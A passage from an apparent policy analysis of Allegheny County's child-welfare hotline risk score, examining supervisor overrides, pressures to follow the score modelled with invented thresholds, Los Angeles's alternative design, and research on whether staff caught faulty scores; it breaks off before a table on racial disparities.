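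That seems better than a stronger default. If the only choices are to investigate or to close, a supervisor who believes the teenager is at risk but sees no use in an investigation has to override. If the supervisor can send the family to a mental health or school program instead, much of the disagreement disappears, and nobody has to decide whether the score was right. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page does describe this kind of choice, with staff using the score to decide whether to investigate, offer services or referrals, or give "other less intrusive supports".

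Some overrides are also to be expected because the model is imperfect. If two children are picked at random from past investigations, one later removed from home and one not, the second version of the model scores the removed child higher about 76% of the time. That is useful, but it leaves plenty of room for a supervisor to correct the score using information the model lacks.

### How often supervisors overrode the default

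The county has published figures for the first version of the tool, and two Stanford researchers have supplied some for later years. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared children referred from late October 2019 onward with children referred before the county had any tool, and scored the earlier group retrospectively.

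| Period | Unit counted | Flagged and screened in | Flagged and screened out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool (scored later) | Children | 51% | 49% | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
| First full year of the tool | Referrals | 63% | 37% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| December 2016 to November 2018 | Referrals | 61% | 39% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
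| August 2016 to May 2018 | Children | 79% | 21% | Cheng and colleagues |
| From late October 2019 | Children | 82% | 18% | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |

The override rate may hardly have changed, even though the figures in this table fall from 39% to 18%. The 39% counts referrals and the 18% counts children. Cheng and colleagues, who also counted children, found a rate of 21% under the first version. The drop from 21% to 18% is small, and the two figures come from studies with different methods. The later study groups referrals that arrive within 14 days of each other and counts the whole group as screened in if staff screened in any of them. It also covers the start of the pandemic.

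The baseline is uncertain too. In the older records used to build the first model, staff had screened in 75% of the group that the rule would have flagged. If that is the right comparison, staff screened in a smaller share of high-scoring referrals after the default was introduced than before. But a change in state law brought in many more reports from January 2015, and between then and the launch, staff screened in only 51% of high-scoring children, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's count. Anyone who quotes an override rate should give the dates, the version of the tool and the unit counted.

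Staff departed from the low-risk protocol about as often as from the high-risk one. From late October 2019, they screened in 19% of the children the low-risk protocol covered, down from 31% of similar children before the tool was introduced.

### Who may override, and what they must write

Only a supervisor can override the high-risk protocol. This was a smaller change for supervisors than for call screeners. Before 2016, screeners collected information and supervisors decided. The county then asked screeners to recommend a decision as well, partly because administrators wanted more people to take part in screening.

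Leaving the override to supervisors makes sense, because they have more experience and can compare a referral with others across the hotline. But the screener usually spoke to the caller, and a screener who thinks a flagged referral should be closed has to persuade the supervisor to do the extra work of closing it. An agency could make this easier by recording the screener's recommendation separately and letting the supervisor adopt the screener's reasons instead of writing new ones.

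From the first version on, the county required supervisors to document overrides and said it would review them. Some record is necessary. If a supervisor closes a referral with a score of 20 and the child is later hurt, someone will need to know why the supervisor closed it, and a pattern in the reasons for overrides could reveal a fault in the model.

A supervisor's reason for a decision is different from a report that the score looks wrong, though, and the county had a good idea for separating them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) promised a new function for reporting a score that seemed "wrong/surprising" and said that the research team would review every reported referral anonymously. When the county updated the guide in April 2019, the function existed, but the guide no longer mentioned researchers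 or anonymous review. Staff later complained that their feedback disappeared or was answered with a lecture. An override needs a name on it because someone has to answer for the decision, but a report of a suspicious score can be anonymous, and people will send more reports if the reply can't embarrass them.

### What staff thought of the tool, and what management wanted

Hornby Zeller surveyed the call screeners about two months after the launch and again in 2017. Sixteen of 21 answered the first survey, and 18 people answered the second. Both groups were small but included most of the call screeners.

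In the second survey, everyone who answered the question felt adequately prepared to use the tool, and 17 of 18 said they understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Fifteen had at least occasionally seen a score that looked inaccurate given what they knew about the family, and one complained that the score "frequently has nothing to do with" the situation. Eight thought the tool would improve screening, eight expected no effect, and two thought it would make screening worse.

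Leaving aside mandatory referrals, seven of 18 screeners in the survey said they always or mostly used the tool to inform their recommendations, and five said they rarely or never did.

Hornby Zeller recommended that the county "increase user buy-in" and suggested setting benchmarks for use, such as 85% of call screeners reporting by March 2018 that they used the tool always or almost always. This was the consultants' suggestion, not a target that managers adopted. But it was consistent with the goals administrators had described to them before the launch, which included a culture of decisions based on data and more uniform screening. In 2019 the department wrote that its work to move staff away from an "allegation-only focus" was "just beginning".

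The suggested benchmark has a flaw that any agency could repeat. A screener who considers a score of 17 and still recommends closing the referral has used the tool properly, but might answer either yes or no when asked whether the tool informed the recommendation. A manager who wants a higher percentage will be tempted to count how often screeners agree with the score instead, because agreement is much easier to measure.

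### Keeping the model's workings from staff

Staff who want to dispute a score need some idea of how it was produced. Allegheny's administrators told them little about this because they feared staff would manipulate the inputs.

The fear was reasonable, because screeners can affect a score indirectly. They add people to the referral, and the second version of the model also counted the allegation, which the first had ignored. The department had thought screeners could weigh the allegation better on their own, but it gave in when staff asked for the change, because this "increased their confidence in the score". A screener who knew how much each category of allegation counted might have chosen one that kept a doubtful referral at 17.

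But the secrecy was a poor safeguard. The county had published the full list of the second model's variables in an appendix to its methodology report, where any screener who wanted to cheat could have read it. The county also kept a record of every time the software calculated a score, including the value of each variable for each person. Analysts could have searched those records for referrals that someone had run again after removing a name or changing the allegation. That would have taken some work, but it would have targeted the screeners who cheated and let the others learn how the tool worked.

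Publishing the weights would not have helped staff much, because the second model uses 126 variables, many of which overlap. Writing about a similar model in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2021) explain that when variables are closely related, the weight on any one of them does not show how much it contributes to the prediction by itself. A screener who read that a father's jail record had a small weight could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

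The designers of Allegheny's first model wanted scores they could explain. They tested a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and estimated that it would flag 77% of the children later placed in foster care, compared with 58% for the simpler model they were using. But they could not clearly explain why the random forest gave one person a higher score than another, so they recommended keeping the simpler model's score for staff and adding the random forest only as an extra flag.

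To explain an override, a supervisor needs to know only which records raised the score most, not the weight of every factor. If the software showed that a score was high mainly because of the father's records, a supervisor who knew that the father was in jail could give that as the reason for the override, and an analyst could check it. Without this information, the supervisor can only write that the score seems too high for the allegation.

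Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In November 2016 the county corrected faults involving missing or duplicate identification numbers. Later it discovered that agencies had changed how they classified mental health diagnoses, so some variables no longer matched the data used to build the model. The department acknowledged that it had relied on analysts to notice such problems. Call screeners, who look at scores all day, might have noticed them sooner if they had known what the model was supposed to count.

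### Using the score after the hotline has decided

Los Angeles County avoided the override problem by running its model after the screening decision. California's Department of Social Services had advised against using a predictive model at any specific decision point, so the county placed its model between decisions. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate without seeing a score, and the model runs overnight on the investigations they have opened.

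If an investigation falls in the riskiest 10% and involves a child aged 10 or younger, staff see the label "Enhanced Support" but no number. Other investigations get no label. The county chose not to prescribe a single response, so supervisors can, for example, review all the records before the first visit, consult a senior manager early or bring in a community organization.

The family is already under investigation, so there is no screening decision to override. A supervisor who thinks the label is mistaken loses little except some time by going along with it. The county also gives staff a short summary of the family's history for every investigation, labeled or not, with a link for reporting errors. Allegheny's supervisors lacked something similar.

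The design has drawbacks. Everyone working on the investigation, including the caseworker, can see the label, which Allegheny has tried to prevent. Los Angeles watched for sudden changes in removals during its trial. The model also can't help a child whose referral the hotline has wrongly closed, because it is used only on open investigations.

Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that the approach began in three regional offices in 2021, expanded from June 2025 and had reached 18 offices by April 2026. The last office joined in June and was due to start in late summer. They also report fewer deaths and near-fatal injuries after labeled investigations in the pilot offices than after similar investigations elsewhere.

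Since July 2025 the county has also used low scores, which brings the model much closer to a screening decision. In a few offices, software flags certain new investigations in the lower half of the risk range so staff can consider closing them before anyone visits. The rules exclude serious allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse, and families with an open case or earlier confirmed maltreatment. In the first five months, the software flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices.

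Staff are under little pressure to follow these flags, because the investigation goes ahead unless they act to close it. They read the hotline's account of the call and, if it worries them, let the investigation proceed. Closing it requires agreement at the review meeting, a senior manager's approval, and a recorded reason. In Allegheny, the score determines what happens to a high-scoring referral unless somebody intervenes, whereas in Los Angeles the hotline's original decision is the default for a low-scoring one.

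Through these checks, all three offices found that the software sometimes gave low scores to reports of neglect that clearly needed an investigation, because the family had little history on record. In the truant teenager's case, the problem was too many records.

Los Angeles also noticed that disagreeing carefully takes time. A caseworker who gathers information for a review and then sees the investigation closed is immediately back in line for a new one. The Torrance office now counts the review work toward the caseworker's load. Supervisors check the referrals first so that nobody proposes closing one just to get the credit.

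From May 2026 the county planned to spend three months collecting the reasons for all these decisions, including why staff had rejected a flag or continued an investigation. Allegheny could do something similar by asking supervisors to write a sentence explaining their decision on every referral under the high-risk protocol, so that they could no longer avoid writing by agreeing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services counted 11,751 discretionary referrals in 2017. If the protocol covered a quarter of these, supervisors across the hotline would write about eight sentences a day in total.

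## Working out what a screener risks by disagreeing

A supervisor who disagrees with a high score can override it and face paperwork and possible blame, or follow it and send someone on a needless visit to a family. A small model of this choice shows how staff can end up following a score they don't believe, and which burdens a manager could most usefully reduce.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) sets out the basic model for people such as judges and doctors who take advice from an algorithm. The version below uses the hotline's terms and adds a penalty for workload. It describes the supervisor's decision, but a call screener choosing a recommendation faces much the same problem.

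### The choice without pressure

Let p be the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the child needs help, after reading the whole file, including the score. Let M measure how bad it would be for the supervisor to miss a child who needs help, and F how bad it would be to order a needless investigation. Both may differ from the harm to the child and the family.

Screening the referral out is a mistake only if the child needs help, so its expected loss is p × M. Screening it in is a mistake only if the child doesn't need help, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. The supervisor does better to screen out when p × M is smaller than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is below F / (F + M).

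All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the supervisor thinks missing a child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, so F = 1 and M = 9. The threshold is then 0.10, so the supervisor closes any referral where the child has less than a one-in-ten chance of needing help.

The score can change this decision without any pressure, because it can change p. A supervisor who would have put the chance at 0.05, but raises it to 0.12 on seeing a score of 19, should screen the referral in. McLaughlin and Spiess separate this effect from a change in the threshold, which happens when decision-makers are worse off simply for disagreeing with the advice, as they are under pressure to follow the score.

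### Adding blame, scrutiny and complaints

When a referral falls under the high-risk protocol, a supervisor who overrides it faces two further burdens. The first, b, is the extra blame if the child later comes to harm. The second, k, is the effort and scrutiny that come with every override, such as writing an explanation and answering the analytics team's questions. Screening in a referral, whatever its score, also brings a burden, w, which is caseworkers' complaints about workload.

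The expected loss from overriding is now p × (M + b) + k, and the expected loss from following the score is (1 − p) × F + w. The threshold for a high score is therefore (F + w − k) / (F + M + b). With a lower score there is nothing to override, so b and k do not apply and the threshold is (F + w) / (F + M).

With b = 5, k = 0.4 and w = 0.4, again invented, the thresholds are:

| Pressure on the supervisor | Threshold for a high score | Threshold for a low score |
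|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| From managers only (b and k) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| From caseworkers only (w) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| From both | 0.067 | 0.14 |

Managers discourage screening out, and caseworkers discourage screening in. For high scores, these pressures partly cancel, because the caseworkers' complaints raise the threshold from 0.04 to 0.067. But the complaints raise the threshold for low scores by more, so the gap between the two thresholds grows from 0.06 to about 0.073.

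Say the supervisor estimates that two children each have a 0.12 chance of needing help, but one has a high score and the other a low score. Without pressure, the supervisor would send a caseworker to both, but with both kinds of pressure, only the high-scoring child gets a visit. If the estimate for each child were 0.08, the supervisor would close both referrals without pressure, but would investigate the high-scoring one under pressure. The pressure makes decisions follow the score more closely without changing the supervisor's opinion of the children. A manager who looked only at the total number of investigations might not notice, because needless visits to some families could offset missed visits to others.

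Blame (b) and paperwork (k) also affect overrides differently. In the example, b alone lowers the high-score threshold from 0.10 to 0.067, while k alone lowers it to 0.06, although k is much smaller. This is because the supervisor faces k on every override but b only in the unlikely event that the child comes to harm. A supervisor who is certain that a child is safe has no reason to fear b, but if k is larger than F + w, they will never override, however certain they are. McLaughlin and Spiess noted this feature of fixed burdens and thought it less realistic for most of the cases they had in mind. It does fit settings where a designer imposes a burden on every departure from the advice, as Allegheny does by requiring a written explanation.

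Even a short form can affect the decision when a child's safety is at stake. The supervisor fills it in to spare a family an investigation, so the effort should be compared with F, the weight a needless investigation carries for the supervisor. The family bears most of the harm of such an investigation. If the supervisor feels little of that harm, F is small, and a few minutes of typing can be enough to make them let the investigation go ahead.

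### Bail judges and the protection of following advice

The best evidence that a recommendation changes what people risk by making a mistake comes from Kentucky's courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 decisions by judges on whether arrested people had to post money to leave jail. A points system rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the rating system stayed the same.

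After the law changed, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk ratings before the change, which suggests that the recommendations affected their decisions by doing more than conveying information.

The law also required judges to consider the rating, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. Close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the recommendation by itself still increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge would have learned nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, but their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15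 points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, an article on the study, that a bail judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision, because nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. Once the legislature recommended leniency, Albright told her, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". A hotline has a similar imbalance. If a child is harmed after a supervisor closed the referral, people will ask who closed it, whereas a needless investigation usually ends without anyone asking who approved it.

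The Kentucky result supports b only indirectly, because it concerns judges who followed lenient advice, while b is the extra blame for rejecting cautious advice. Albright offers anecdotes as evidence of that blame, such as calls to remove Milwaukee's district attorney after a man released on low bail, contrary to his risk assessment, committed a lethal crime. Judges who departed from Kentucky's recommendation also had to give a reason, though a few words on the phone were enough, and some may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's policy. In the abstract posted on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright more cautiously attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include any of these.

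The closest match at the hotline is the low-risk protocol, which gives supervisors similar protection when they close a referral. Suppose this protection reduces M from 9 to 6 for those referrals. With w still at 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.20, and the supervisor closes referrals with up to twice the risk they would accept without pressure. A review of overrides would miss these cases too.

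*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides better evidence about cautious advice. Judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and returned to normal shortly afterward. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have prevented little of it. The model predicts this pattern if elections increase b. Elections could also increase M by making judges more afraid of any release that goes wrong, but in either case the judges changed their decisions because of public scrutiny.

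*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which holding people socially accountable reduced automation bias, the tendency to go along with a system's mistakes. Whether scrutiny makes people more or less obedient to a machine probably depends on what they have to answer for. If supervisors had to account for needless investigations as well as overrides, F would rise. With b = 5 and no other pressure, raising F from 1 to about 1.56 would bring the threshold back to 0.10.

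Managers probably can't remove b entirely, either. McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can arise from loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If a supervisor treats the recommended action as the normal one, harm that follows an override feels to the supervisor like a loss they caused. A supervisor who felt such losses twice as strongly would have a threshold of about 0.053 in the example, even if nobody reviewed overrides.

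### Caution after a child's death

Research on child deaths concerns M more than b. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, argue that agencies can be expected to investigate too much because a missed child is likely to bring bad publicity and political pressure. Jagannathan and Camasso (2017), in *Social outrage and organizational behavior*, argue that deaths from maltreatment, and the outrage that often follows, change the rules child protection workers and their agencies use to make decisions.

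The pattern is plausible, but there is little evidence about hotlines. In *Media Reports of Child Deaths and the Relationship to Foster Care*, Yelderman, Wood and Summers (2021) found that fewer children left foster care in months with more news articles about child deaths, but more left the following month. Workers may have postponed sending children home while the news was fresh. Some advocates believe the reactions are larger and speak of "foster care panics", a term The Appeal uses for a rise in removals and a fall in reunifications after a widely reported death. However, removals and exits from foster care are not screening decisions, and staff other than screeners make them.

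Screeners would feel this kind of fear even at a hotline with no risk score. If a death in the news raised M from 9 to 14, the threshold would fall to 0.067 for every referral, whereas an increase in b would lower it only for referrals under the high-risk protocol. A manager could therefore compare the weeks before and after a publicized death. If screen-ins rose at every score, staff had probably become more cautious in general. A rise mainly among flagged referrals would more likely mean that staff feared blame for disagreeing with the score.

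### Whether small costs change decisions

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives a result much like the one for k. A person may sensibly accept an AI's answer even when their own would be right more often, because working out their own takes effort.

In an online experiment, 180 people had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. For each one, they could accept the AI's label or choose their own. When they were simply paid for each correct label, they accepted the AI's answer about half the time without trying to label the image themselves. When the researchers turned half of that payment into a bonus for correct labels that participants had chosen themselves, acceptance fell to 13%.

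The bonus did not make people more accurate. They labeled 63.2% of images correctly with it and 64.3% without it. Many collected the money by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. A bonus offered only where the AI was unsure worked somewhat better, cutting acceptance to 20% and raising accuracy to 65.3%.

Small incentives can change how often people follow an algorithm, but participants in this experiment were playing a game for pennies, with no child involved. They could also avoid the effort of thinking by accepting the AI's answer, whereas a supervisor under pressure has already decided that the score is wrong and only has to write down why. The experiment is more useful as a warning about remedies, because an agency that rewarded overrides would probably get more of them without getting better decisions. Making a justified override quicker to record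 would lower k without paying anyone to disagree.

### How workload changes screening

The evidence on w comes from *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, in which Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 64,870 referrals to a child welfare agency with a risk model. They do not name the county, but two of them worked for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, and the score and protocols they describe match Allegheny's.

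Supervisors screened in fewer referrals when the agency was busier. For every ten additional open cases across the agency, the chance of screening in fell by about 0.9%, from a baseline of 47.6%. One more referral per screener that day was associated with a fall of about 2.7%. The agency's open cases ranged from about 1,640 to 2,130, so the difference between a quiet month and a busy one could be considerable.

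Staff might close more referrals on busy days because the calls are less serious, for example after a publicity campaign, rather than because of the workload. Tang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the number of screeners scheduled for each shift, which affects how busy each person is but probably has little to do with how serious the calls are. Their main results held.

They also found that staff departed from the score more often when the number of open cases was high or low than when it was moderate. Staff closed more high-scoring referrals in busy periods and accepted more low-scoring ones in quiet periods. This is roughly what should happen if w raises both thresholds when caseworkers are overloaded and lowers them when they have time.

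A later version of the study, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, found this pattern for open cases but not for open investigations. This fits the model poorly, because a screened-in referral first adds an investigation and becomes a case only if the agency decides the family needs services. Caseworkers' complaints should therefore depend at least as much on investigations. Neither version measured complaints, so supervisors may have been reacting to the numbers themselves or to general tiredness.

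Tang and colleagues reasonably consider the adjustment useful, since the risk model doesn't account for how busy the agency is. The later version found that investigations tended to take longer when more of them were open, so each new one may delay help to other families. The part of w that reflects this delay is a real harm of a needless investigation and belongs in F. A supervisor who closes a doubtful referral in a busy week may be protecting a child already on a caseworker's list. Only the rest of w, such as the wish to avoid an argument with a colleague, is pressure in the sense meant here.

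The study doesn't test the prediction that pressure from both sides widens the gap in screen-ins between high and low scores. A test would require comparing referrals that staff had judged equally risky. Allegheny could do this using the low, medium or high ratings that call screeners give before running the tool. An analyst could compare referrals with the same rating but scores of 17 and 18, which fall on either side of the threshold for the high-risk protocol, and check whether the difference in screen-ins was larger in busy periods.

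### When pressure might improve decisions

The example so far assumes that managers and supervisors agree about M and F. McLaughlin and Spiess assume this too, but they acknowledge that if the two disagree, a penalty for rejecting advice may improve decisions.

Suppose the supervisor thinks that missing a child is four times as bad as a needless investigation, while managers think it is nine times as bad, so the supervisor's threshold is 0.20 and the managers want 0.10. Setting b at 5 lowers the supervisor's threshold for high scores to 0.10. Allegheny's managers thought staff paid too little attention to long-term risk, so they could defend some pressure on these grounds.

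The defense has two weaknesses. The pressure corrects decisions only where the score is high, so a supervisor who gives too little weight to missing a child will still miss those with low scores. It also leaves the disagreement about values unstated, when managers could tell staff how to weigh the two mistakes. If the problem is instead that the supervisor's p is inaccurate, only evidence about what happened to the children can show it.

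If managers and staff agree about the costs, McLaughlin and Spiess advise making the distorting recommendation less often, and making none when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. In Allegheny, this might mean starting the high-risk protocol at a score of 19 instead of 18, or dropping it for older teenagers. Supervisors would still have the score but fewer defaults to override.

### Pride, colleagues and doubt

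The model leaves out professional pride. Many people dislike approving something they believe is wrong, and an experienced supervisor may dislike it a great deal. If the supervisor lost 0.4 in self-respect by going along with a mistaken score, that would cancel all of k in the example. Pride may help explain why Allegheny's supervisors kept closing the referrals of about one in five flagged children despite the pressure some of them described.

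It also treats the decision as one person's, although supervisors talk to call screeners and to each other. A colleague who agrees that a score of 19 makes no sense can improve the supervisor's estimate of p and share the blame, which lowers b. Douglas County's screening teams presumably get both benefits. Discussion can also make disagreeing riskier if the call screener has recommended an investigation, because a supervisor who closes the referral then has to explain going against both the score and the recommendation.

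The greatest simplification is treating a screener's judgment as a single probability, p. After six minutes with a file, a screener might think that the child is probably fine, not "0.08", and may be unsure how much to trust that feeling. A supervisor in doubt has a good reason to defer to the score but may also be afraid to override it, and might not be able to tell which motive prevailed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that people with less experience, or less information about the case, will depend more on a recommendation, as newer hotline staff seem to. Fear of blame therefore has the most influence on the decisions that supervisors are least sure about, which are also those where the score is most likely to reflect information they lack.

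## Checking whether staff are right when they disagree with the score

A supervisor who gives in to a score of 19 sometimes makes a better decision than they would have made alone. If the family's records point to a danger that the caller didn't know about, the pressure to agree with the score has protected a child, even if the supervisor resented it. Pressure does harm only when the supervisor's own judgment would have been better, and it is hard to find out how often that happens.

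When staff and the score disagree, looking up what later happened to the children doesn't reliably show which was right. The screening decision affects what happens next, and nobody learns what a caseworker would have found in a home that no caseworker visited. Scores that were wrong for technical reasons would help, because researchers could see whether staff followed them. Allegheny County accidentally produced such scores at its child abuse hotline, where doing so deliberately would have been unethical.

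### A fault that gave staff the wrong scores

In the tool's first years, the county's software looked up a family's records each time a call screener ran the score. Some of these lookups wrongly returned zero. A child with four earlier referrals might enter the model as having none, which would tend to make the score too low. Call screeners did not know about the fault, but they could read the correct records in the county's databases.

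In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to find out whether staff followed wrong scores. They ran recalculated inputs through the same model to get the score each referral should have had. They then compared the displayed score, the corrected score and the decision for 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, all of which staff were free to close.

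Some of the differences between the two scores were due to hindsight. If the county identified someone as the perpetrator only after the call, the recalculated score uses information that was unavailable at the time. The researchers thought such changes probably affected the score less than the faulty lookups did.

A longer 2022 version of the study reports that, of 10,946 referrals, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in only 22%. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10% of referrals had a score that was wrong by more than five points. But even a small error near the threshold could change whether the "mandatory screen-in" flag appeared. Based on the corrected scores, 2,849 referrals should have displayed the flag, but only 891 did. Another 41 displayed it by mistake.

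The missing flags also affect how to read the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that supervisors screened out 21% of flagged children. That figure is based on the corrected scores. Many of those children had no flag at the time, so their supervisors had nothing to override. When the flag did appear, supervisors seem to have overridden it for a quarter to a third of referrals, depending on which version of the faulty-score study one uses.

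### Scores that were too low

Across the whole scale, staff decisions followed the corrected score, which staff had never seen, more closely than the displayed score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, referrals showing the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not that score was correct.

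Referrals that should have had the flag were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score staff saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for disagreeing with the score. Among investigations with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency went on to provide services in more than half of those where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

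However, staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A call screener who reads about a child's four earlier referrals and recommends a visit will tend to agree with the corrected score, which counts the same four referrals. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova think access to the original records was a key reason staff did so well. If so, a hotline that had screeners read only the score to save time would lose this protection against wrong scores.

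The fault also didn't affect referrals at random. The 2022 version found that other facts about a referral partly predicted whether its score would be wrong, so it compared referrals with the same corrected score, allowing for the month, the call screener and the type of allegation. Staff were still more likely to investigate when the displayed score had been too low. The study estimated that a referral that otherwise had a 50% chance of investigation would have had a 63% chance if its displayed score was too low. The agency was also more likely to provide services to these families. Apparently they were at higher risk than even the corrected score showed, and staff had noticed.

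### Scores that were too high

The pressure staff described in 2021 was to agree with high scores. Judging that pressure depends mostly on whether staff can recognize when a high score is wrong, and there is much less evidence about that.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported that staff screened in 66% of all referrals that displayed the flag, but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They took this as a sign that staff were more likely to override a mistaken flag. But if only about 41 referrals displayed the flag by mistake, as in the later version, the 57% could easily be off by 15 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

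Comparing the wrongly flagged referrals with similar unflagged ones is a better way to detect pressure, because staff should have treated both groups the same way. The 2022 version made this comparison and found the opposite tendency. The mistaken flag and the inflated score that came with it would have raised a 50% chance of investigation to about 71%. The resulting investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, and they described the pattern only as a hint. Still, we would expect this pattern if a flag led staff to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone, whether because they felt pressure or because they believed the flag.

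The 1,958 missing flags offer a larger sample. Staff screened in about the same share of high-risk referrals with and without the flag. But most of the referrals with missing flags also had scores that were too low, and those families tended to be at higher risk. After allowing for that, a missing flag would have reduced an even chance of investigation to about 45%. So the flag seems to have had a modest influence in the tool's first 17 months. It may have had more by 2021, when staff described monthly reviews of their overrides.

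*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found a similar imbalance in a longer run of data, covering 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. A score that was too low raised the chance of investigation by 12 percentage points compared with a correct score of the same value, while one that was too high reduced it by less than four. The study suggests that inflated scores may be harder to spot, and that staff may worry more about missing a child than about making an unnecessary visit. Both explanations seem plausible. A call screener can find earlier referrals that a low score left out, but proof that a family is safe is much harder to find.

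The direction of people's errors varies. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova cite research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offenses, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. So the hotline staff's success with low scores doesn't show that people are generally good at catching a machine's mistakes.

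### New and experienced call screeners

Many of the staff in the faulty-score study had learned to read the county's records before the score was introduced. If that was why they corrected the score's errors, the hotline could lose their skill as they leave.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this by dividing 76 call screeners into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had worked regularly before and after the tool was introduced, 16 junior screeners had started afterward, and 49 were temporary or occasional staff. In referrals without a flag, senior and temporary screeners were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low, and junior screeners about 15 points. The newer staff were as good at responding to these errors as the experienced staff, even though their decisions generally followed the score a little more closely.

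That is reassuring for a hotline with high turnover, but the newer staff worked within earshot of people who had done the job for years. New staff might do worse in an office where nobody had worked without a score.

A screener's experience may matter more when a supervisor has to override a flag. Among flagged referrals that senior screeners had handled, supervisors were about five percentage points less likely to screen in those with an inflated score than those with a correct one. There was no such drop for referrals from junior and temporary screeners. Senior screeners might be better at explaining why a family doesn't need a visit, but the differences between the groups were too uncertain for the researchers to draw a firm conclusion.

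### What staff know and the model does not

A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The faulty-score study can't fully measure such errors, because it mostly treats the corrected score as the right answer. For example, it would count the truant teenager's score of 19 as correct.

Kawakami and colleagues describe staff using several kinds of information that the model lacked. One was the caller's motive, which matters when feuding parents keep reporting each other. Cheng and colleagues watched a call screener review a referral from a divorced couple. The couple had called about each other three times, no investigation had confirmed any of the reports, and the screener thought they were retaliation. Someone who has heard both parents' stories can see that the calls come from one quarrel, while the model counts them as separate signs of risk. But feuding parents sometimes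 tell the truth, and after three unconfirmed reports a screener may dismiss a fourth too quickly.

The hotline's override in the case of the jailed father, who had no contact with the child, is the easiest kind to check, because an analyst can remove him from the data and rerun the score. One call screener wanted to be able to remove items this way to see "what kind of score would this person get". But the model was predicting two years ahead, and a father who is in jail today may be home by then.

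In the case of the visiting relative, correcting the existing records would not have revealed the danger, because staff knew about it only from the caller. They investigated despite the low score, so staff who use their own knowledge are not always looking for reasons to close a referral.

In other examples, screeners considered how the facts related to each other. One complained that a family's score was high again when an anonymous caller repeated a report the agency had just investigated and closed. Another disregarded a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life. A third recommended investigating a mother of four despite a score of only 11. A friend had accused her of using drugs, some of the children were young, one had recently been truant, and some had serious dental problems. The screener said one or two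 of these facts alone would not have been enough.

These accounts come from the staff themselves, so they probably make the staff's reasoning look better than it always is. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) looked for more systematic evidence in past screening decisions. They developed a way to estimate which referrals different screeners would treat alike, even though only one screener had handled each. They found some referrals that screeners consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained to predict removal did not, which makes sense because a family can need help without the child needing to leave home. However, the researchers acknowledge that screeners could all share the same mistaken belief or prejudice, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

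### Racial gaps with and without staff judgment

People often distrust screeners' discretion because screeners may be prejudiced. But the score can also disadvantage Black families, because they tend to appear in more public records than White families, and many of those records raise the score.

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that would have screened in every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The revised results, from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, are:

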